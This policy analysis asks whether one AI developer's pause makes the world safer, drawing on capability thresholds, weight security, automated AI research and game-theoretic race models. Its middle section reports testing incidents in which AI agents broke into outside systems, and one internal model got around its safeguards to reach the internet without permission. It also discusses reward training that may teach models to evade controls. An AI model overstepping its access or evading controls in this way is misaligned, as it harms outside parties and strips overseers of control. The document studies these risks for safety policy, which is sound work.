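A company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but protecting people against a new disease takes much longer. Vaccines need trials and factories, and better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment take years to put in place. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. An interval of four to seven months would have ended before anyone outside a trial received a dose.

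Some precautions are faster. For example, governments could tighten the checks companies make before selling synthetic DNA, and a company that pauses can warn officials about what its model can do. These measures make an attack harder or bring an earlier response, but they do not remove a weakness permanently, as a software fix does.

The interval may not be four to seven months in biology, where open models could be closer to the frontier than they are in cyber, or further behind. AISI measured only cyber abilities and warned readers not to draw conclusions about others.

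The number of companies that must get their safeguards right is a bigger problem. Suppose five developers eventually build models with dangerous biological capabilities, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its model out of the wrong hands. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. An attacker needs just one unprotected model, so the other four developers' safeguards would not stop the attack. If the unprotected model has open weights, nobody can correct the mistake afterward.

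The company that pauses first therefore delays the danger but cannot prevent it. Its rivals don't all have to stop on the same day, because those still well below the threshold add little to the danger. But all developers need to follow a common minimum standard that requires them to have adequate safeguards before they reach the threshold and bars them from publishing the weights of any model beyond that threshold.

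A company can meet such a standard without pausing, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made similar preparations the next month, as its models approached the "High" level for biology. A rule that made every developer stop as soon as one model reached a threshold would have stopped Anthropic even though its safeguards were ready.

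Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, sets two danger thresholds. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with that model in September 2026, labels them CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models. These protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security for the model's weights.

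CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Here Anthropic has in mind more capable attackers, such as a team with moderate resources and expert support. It promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early.

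At CB-2, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past its filters reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if its rivals do not. A company could therefore cross CB-2, apply every safeguard it has promised and continue without a pause, yet fall short of what it believes the whole industry needs. Unlike at CB-1, where the lack of a pause can reasonably mean that the safeguards are adequate, at CB-2 it may mean only that the company has kept a weaker promise.

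### One company's weak security is everyone's problem

Someone who steals the weights of a model that a company has withheld can use it much like an open-weight model, without waiting for other developers to catch up.

What happens next depends on who stole the weights. Criminals might sell them or publish them for anyone to use. A government would have more reason to keep them secret and use the model itself. In either case, the company might not discover the theft, and would then still believe its pause was protecting people.

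Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger security before training because of the danger of theft. For the same reason, a shared standard for biological risks has to cover security as well as release. Suppose developer A trains a dangerous model, doesn't release it and guards it well. Three months later, developer B trains an equally dangerous model and releases it with careful filters, but guards it badly. B's customers may never get any dangerous help, but a thief who steals B's model can still undo everything that A's pause achieved.

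The security a developer needs depends on who might attack. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the outside software employees install. For new weapons, it recommends roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by states and notes that Anthropic no longer promises to reach it on its own. Karnofsky says the highest level is not yet possible.

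An agreement among developers or governments could make it somewhat easier to protect models from theft. Anthropic's recommendation for new weapons bases the necessary security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of shared rules. If more of the countries and companies able to steal a model joined such a system, each developer would have fewer capable attackers to defend against. A single company cannot bring that about by pausing.

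## Is one company's pause enough for AI that could escape control or build its successors?

The two capabilities that made Wasil doubt a company-level pause in 2023 can cause harm even if no one outside the company uses the model. A model can escape its developers' control while they test it or speed up AI research while they use it. Withholding such a model from customers removes little of the danger, so a useful pause has to limit what the company itself does with the model.

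### Why one company's failure is a warning about the others

Frontier developers build their models in much the same way. They train a large network to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then reward it for completing tasks, often using a program to check the results. They also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If rewarding a model for high scores teaches it to get around anything that prevents a high score, this will probably happen at every company that uses the method. A company that finds its model evading controls therefore has some evidence that its rivals' models may do so too.

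How much we can infer about other companies' models from a fault in one company's model depends on the cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the industry's usual training methods produce the fault in models of a certain strength. If they do, 90% of the developers that reach that strength will have the fault in their models. If they don't, only 10% will, through their own mistakes. Before any testing, the chance that company B's model has the fault is 26%. Once company A finds the fault in its own model, the chance of a common cause rises to 69% and the chance that B's model has the fault rises to 65%. If B finds it too, the chance for company C's model is 86%. These numbers are invented, but A's discovery would matter much less to B only if there were good reason to think that such faults come from individual companies' mistakes.

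In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had entered outside systems during testing. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model also got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work afterwards.

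People disagree about what caused the incidents. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and did not show that the model had bad goals. It later backed away from this view, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger thezvi. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto thought the politics would be the same whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry.

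Who should stop depends partly on why a model attacked real machines. If testers accidentally connect a hacking exercise to the real internet, a model told to break into machines may attack real ones even if it has no tendency to escape. Other developers should then check their own test setups, but they have no reason to stop training. If a model can tell that it has left the exercise and carries on anyway, every developer with similar training methods should expect the same from its own models. These incidents happened at four companies, so it is hard to blame one careless team. The cause is still uncertain, because the companies may share bad testing habits as well as training methods.

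Rivals can learn from a failure only if they hear about it in enough detail. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to regularly assess the risk of loss of control at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls regular assessment of a whole company much more promising for this kind of danger than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Assessors with inside access to several companies could notice a shared fault before it has caused an accident at each of them.

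Hubinger's argument from 2023 is still somewhat persuasive here. Each developer has to test its own models, and the others can learn what to look for from the leader's failure. If B used different rewards and its model doesn't have the fault, stopping B gains little, and everyone loses a chance to learn which methods avoid the problem.

The argument works only if the tests detect the problem before it does harm. In the 2026 incidents, the models entered other people's systems while developers were testing them, so a developer that waits for its own test to fail may get the warning and the damage at the same time. A clean result also doesn't prove much if, as Hubinger conceded, nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model would try to do something dangerous.

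If one company has a serious failure, rivals with similarly capable models therefore seem to have good reason to suspend the activity that went wrong, such as running agents with network access, until they have checked for the same fault. Companies with far less capable models have much less reason to stop.

### How a lag can grow during a pause

Automated AI research is a different problem because a rival can gain a great deal from it even if nothing goes wrong. A company that hands much of its coding and experiments to its best model gets the next model sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement (RSI),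 in which AI systems build better successors without human help, might increase the risk of people losing control of them.

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.8 months and the third takes 3.8. If each needs 1.5 times as much, they all take six months. If each needs twice as much, the second takes eight months and the loop slows down.

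*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists several things that could slow AI progress: good ideas may become harder to find, developers may have to retrain models from scratch, and experiments need a lot of computing power. It concludes that none of these is decisive and that progress could still become dramatically faster.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

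Even a partial loop widens the gap in the earlier example, where company A stops for twelve months and company C, which has no threshold, ends up six months ahead. C reaches A's level in month 6. If C's model then doubles the speed of C's research, C is ahead by twelve months of progress at the old pace when A resumes in month 12. A can then use its own model to work at double speed too. But if C's newer models have doubled its speed again by then, the gap still grows, reaching 24 months of progress at the old pace by month 18.

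None of this happens if C has the same threshold and stops there. Hubinger's picture of companies "all blocked on the same spot" also works for automated research, provided the rule covers every company and each one notices when it reaches the threshold. But the companies may all reach it sooner than their lag suggests, because weaker models already speed up research.

A company that stops using its best model for research but keeps selling it may help its rivals overtake it, because a pause can leave existing customers with access to the model, and some of those customers build AI. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited how useful Claude Fable 5 was for AI research, but it backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

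### When does automated research cross a threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that the company achieves in one year what would have taken two. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

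OpenAI set its most serious threshold much higher than Anthropic's in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reached "High" if, compared with 2024, its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose pace of progress had only doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

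Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and gave no help with the other 74%, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the help Claude gives people with work they still lead.

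That help seems considerable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier, so much of model development evidently depends on something other than how quickly employees finish their tasks.

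Estimates of that pace rose during 2026. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR later calculated, from the private version of the same report, that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times and still did not report a sustained doubling.

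On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Anthropic's test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, with a best guess of about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times.

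Five days later, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

Automation may not explain the whole increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A one-off improvement like this can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. METR also thought that causes other than automation had played a large part in late 2025.

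The late arrival of the evidence is still worrying. The trend in METR's data became steeper around October 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the small sample in a staff survey, among other things, and thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. A rule that each company stops when it crosses the threshold is weak if even a company that tries hard to measure its progress learns a year late that it has crossed.

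Outsiders have trouble checking these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is an obstacle to any pause that relies on rivals accepting the leader's evidence, because the best evidence that a self-improvement loop has started may also show rivals how to start one.

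Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had dropped its automatic stop that February. Anthropic's policy instead calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from both staff and models, and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended.

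### A waiting period instead of a stop

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the use of AI to build more capable AI, without halting development. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable, but could still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wanted the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News, a government agency could extend this considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

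A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days because employees keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they spend the 14 days on work that would have taken seven, so the company loses seven days. In general, a wait of *D* days delays research by *D* − *D*/*s* days if the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
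|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait causes little delay while new models help only a little with building their successors, and the delay approaches the full length of the wait as this feedback loop gets stronger. This is an advantage over a threshold, because nobody has to decide exactly when the loop has become dangerous. The wait also limits how often a company can use a new model to build the next one. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such steps a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait allows at most four to six.

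Now suppose only company A waits, it has a three-month lead, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A loses its lead after about 19 generations with a 14-day wait, during the fifth with a 60-day wait, and after the third with a 90-day wait. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so three generations may take well under a year. When models arrive this quickly, a 90-day wait also sets the company back more than the table suggests, because the next model is ready before the company is allowed to use the last one.

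This helps explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days on its own but asked for a law requiring 60 to 90. According to Profile's Russian-language report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and at best 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese competitors. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

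If all three companies observe the same wait, A keeps its lead and the loop slows everywhere. If all American developers wait 90 days and Chinese developers don't, a six-month lead lasts about six generations on the same assumptions. That could be long enough to learn a lot about how the wait works, but a permanent wait in one country is hard to defend because the lead would run out.

A wait helps only if people use the time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's 14 days include about ten business days. The longer wait would leave time to finish the tests, correct some of the faults found and test again. Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

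Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it is observing the wait, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability research. Evaluators inside the company could address the first problem by checking when employees start using a model. The second is harder, because a method for making models follow instructions more reliably may improve both their safety and their usefulness. Anthropic could honestly classify such work as safety research and still speed up its next model. This mostly weakens the company's own promise if it acts alone, but under a law it would give every developer a reason to describe as much of its research as possible as safety work.

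OpenAI proposed something closer to an RSP on the same day. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had safeguards against the dangers of that level, starting with evidence that people can see and understand what the model is doing. Each limit would hold until the company had the required evidence, rather than for a fixed time. But companies would need a common way to measure how capable their models are. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate it differently.

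## Does the world get safer when one company stops and its rivals continue?

Waiting periods and capability limits slow down any company that adopts them alone. If that company is more careful than its rivals, its restraint could make the world more dangerous, because less careful companies would build the most capable models. Anthropic has given this as a reason for not pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar fear among American companies and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

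A pause by one company could make the world less safe in several ways. Rivals might speed up because they would have more customers, investors and staff to win. The paused company's safety research might suffer, since it would no longer have the newest kind of model to study and might have less money. The company might also lose influence over how everyone else builds AI. Remmelt (2026), in *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?*, lists this last worry among the premises of a company that keeps scaling. But Remmelt adds a premise that favors pausing, which is that rivals learn from the leader, so a careful company that stays in front helps less careful ones develop the most advanced AI sooner.

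The effect on safety research is also uncertain. A company that stops capability research can give the spare computing power to its safety researchers, who still have its best model to study. But if the company hurries to catch up after the pause, they may have less time to make new models safe. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden progress leaves people less time to evaluate a system, work out how to improve it and intervene.

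A company that pauses alone might gain influence with governments even as it loses market share. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the usual case against a lone pause ignores many of its possible effects, and notes how strongly governments reacted to Mythos. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its model is dangerous is also more believable than one that issues a warning and carries on.

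These are all side effects, and people can reasonably disagree about their size. The direct effect of stopping is that the company no longer adds the danger of training stronger models.

### How much worse would the rivals have to become?

Suppose three companies create catastrophe risks of 0.5%, 1% and 1% a month (these numbers are invented). If the monthly risks add up to *h*, the risk over 12 months is 1 − exp(−12*h*).

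| What happens | Total risk per month | Risk over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 2.5% | 26% |
| The safest stops and the others don't react | 2% | 21% |
| The safest stops, but half of its danger remains | 2.25% | 24% |
| The safest stops and the others become 10% less dangerous | 1.8% | 19% |
| The safest stops and the others become 25% more dangerous | 2.5% | 26% |
| The safest stops and the others become 40% more dangerous | 2.8% | 29% |
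| One of the riskier companies stops instead | 1.5% | 16% |

The pause produces no net gain in safety if it makes the other two companies 25% more dangerous. If half of the paused company's danger remains, perhaps because its staff still use the model internally, a 12.5% increase is enough to cancel the gain.

More generally, if the company that stops causes a share *q* of the danger, the others cancel the gain by becoming more dangerous by a fraction *q*/(1 − *q*). That is 50% for one of three equally dangerous companies, and about 5% for a company that causes only a twentieth of the danger. The argument against stopping alone is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its rivals. Most companies probably believe this about themselves, and the argument is weak for those that are wrong.

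The chance that a pause persuades rivals to stop can outweigh the harm if they react badly. Suppose the pause usually makes the others 40% more dangerous but sometimes persuades them to stop for the whole year, leaving no risk. If the chance that they stop is about 9%, the average risk comes back down to 26%.

The sum treats each company as a separate source of danger. That makes sense if a model could escape from any of them, but not for misuse, because attackers use the best model they can get.

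### A race with one winner

The calculation assumes how the rivals will react. Game theorists try to derive that reaction from what the rivals want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) did this with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and later models often start from this one.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

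Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety). With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

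This model doesn't include pauses, but we can use its formula to calculate the risk if the leader drops out before the race. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the leader's exit raises the risk from 60% to 90%, because the remaining two are almost level. If the capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the leader's exit lowers the risk from 90% to 50%. When the capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the risk averages 75% whether or not the leader drops out. It falls to 50% if the second-placed team drops out instead, because the leader is then further ahead and can take more care.

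So a leader's withdrawal can make things worse if it leaves two closely matched rivals in the race. But in this model, a team takes precautions only when its lead allows it to, whereas the argument for staying ahead usually assumes that one company has better values or methods. The model's race also ends as soon as one team wins, so no team can stop, learn something and start again.

### When would a leader choose to wait?

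*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety level, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. When that firm is above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends their profits forever. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the safety level.

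Each firm's profit is exp(α*A* − β*A′*), where *A* is its own capability and *A′* is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing by both firms with a pattern they call pacing. In pacing, the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety level and waits there until its rival or the safety level catches up. Once the firms are level with each other, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance with it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level as profitable as it is under the actual hazard.

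| Effective hazard | Which patterns self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing |

The limits compare the danger with the extra profit from going faster. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than advancing alongside safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gains (1 − *g*)α by racing too, because its own speed does not affect the rival's.

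Between the limits, a lone slowdown can fail even though both firms would prefer to pace. In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start tied at the safety level, each would get 0.40 from pacing together and 0.34 from racing, measured relative to its present profits. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gains a short period of safety and loses its lead. It gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing straight away.

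Pacing resembles Hubinger's scenario of companies stopped at the same point, except that no government enforces it. Fear of disaster is enough to make the firms stop, provided that each expects the other to stop when it catches up. The leader must accept losing its lead. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, so the firms may be least willing to wait when they most need to.

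Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, pacing can break down if progress stays hidden for too long, unless the hazard is high enough to sustain it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the hidden period.

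Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. The teams in their model are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, even its own. The results differ because those teams make a single decision, so a team that learns its rival is close cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting, so they can use the same knowledge to respond if a rival speeds up, which makes cheating less attractive. Real companies make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to them, at least until one company is close to winning outright.

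Fudenberg and Koh treat the firms as equally careful. They also assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a paused firm can't speed it up, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

### How far do rivals slow down?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies the rivals' reaction. The paper models three equally capable companies, each of which chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. If all three choose 50%, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

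Each company tries to make this product as large as possible:

exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, where *H* is the average of the total hazards that the three companies create. The second reduces the value of finishing late, where *T* is the finishing time. In the third, Π is a commercial prize, *p* is the company's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the company is worth without it. Finishing a year earlier multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

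A company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces total hazard by enough. Under a rule that binds all three companies, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from finishing later. A company in the race requires 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so the 0.25 becomes 0.75, and it requires another 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

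Gan then held one company at a lower research share and let the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained company | Research share of each rival | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one company almost stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Most of the fall comes directly from that company's own slowdown. By the same formula, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their slowing down accounts for only about four points.

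The rivals slow down in this case, but not always. Gan shows that after one of *N* companies slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies, the threshold is three times *B*. One company's slowdown improves its rivals' odds of winning. If the prize is very large, those better odds give the rivals more to lose from a catastrophe and leave them less to gain from speed. If the prize is small, the better odds mainly make each month of head start more valuable.

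In Gan's example, the lone pause would reduce risk even if the rivals reacted strongly. If both raised their research share to the maximum of 95%, the total hazard each creates would rise by about 21%, and the overall risk would be 68%, still below the 75% without a pause. This result depends on the companies being equally dangerous. If the restrained company caused only a fifth of the danger, as in the invented example, the same reaction would cancel nearly all of the pause's benefit.

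Rivals can also offset some of the benefit of better safety research. If everyone's research becomes 25% more productive and their speed stays the same, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. A paused company that publishes its safety findings would still help, though less than it might hope.

Gan's companies choose their research share once and always put 5% of their computing power into safety, so unlike Armstrong's teams, they cannot cut their precautions to go faster. Gan chose the figure of 2.5 for a year's head start so that racing companies would put 50% into research, and did not base it on market data.

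### What if rivals copy the leader?

In Gan's model, companies do not learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about countries, adds such learning. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up.

In the main example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the model fits them only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would rely more on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months. A rival's reliance on copying therefore provides considerable protection if the rival mostly follows, but little if it could have led.

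This paper also gives the clearest formal support for the claim that restraint by one side can raise total risk. Gan examined a monthly limit on risk and a delay on the models used for research, each applied only in the leading country. Both lowered the risk from the leader's AI but raised total risk worldwide. They slowed the leader mostly near the end, when the follower could catch up and both would have highly capable models. Gan also assumed that the follower's safety research produces half as much knowledge as the leader's in the same time, which makes the follower's progress more dangerous.

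Even without a rival, a company that pauses too late can increase total hazard. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the hazard from keeping a model during a 12-month pause with the hazard the company avoids afterward, when it has more computing power and spends less time at each later level. A pause at the start adds 0.03 to total hazard and avoids 0.20. A pause that begins after month 12.8 of the 18-month period adds more than it avoids, because the model the company keeps is already dangerous.

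This comparison leaves out what researchers learn during a pause. In Gan's other papers, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two-thirds. Learning at a similar rate could easily justify a late pause. The result also assumes that the danger of each step forward rises only in proportion to speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after an early pause could add risk.

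### What is second place worth?

A company or country has less to fear from stopping if the runner-up in the race still does well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this for two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

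A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1, and coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when *C* is at least

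(*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when *C* is at least

(0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*b*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

*P* is the state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *b* measures how much racing improves the odds. In the main case, *b* is 1.5. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results.

| Smallest *C* at which a state should pause | Winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7) |
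|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Both kinds of pause become easier when the winner gains less of an advantage, but a large difference remains between them. When the winner takes everything and losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, each state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Coordination would help them enormously, because neither wants to stop first.

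In this model, a pause lowers the danger even if only one state pauses. If two equal states race, the risk of losing control is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins about 82% of the time, and the risk falls to 12%. If the pausing state's lead is twice what its rival can gain by racing, the risk falls to about 3%. A state with that lead should pause whatever its rival does, but the follower keeps racing unless *C* is at least 3.9.

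The model covers a single decision by two states and ends when one of them succeeds, so the loser never builds a dangerous system. A state can also win while "pausing", so the pause is more like slow, careful development than a real stop.

The companies in Gan's model respond similarly when speed is rewarded less. If a head start matters half as much, they put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues also found less danger when teams cared less about losing. Three quite different models produce this result, so it is probably the most reliable of the group.

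### What would someone have to measure?

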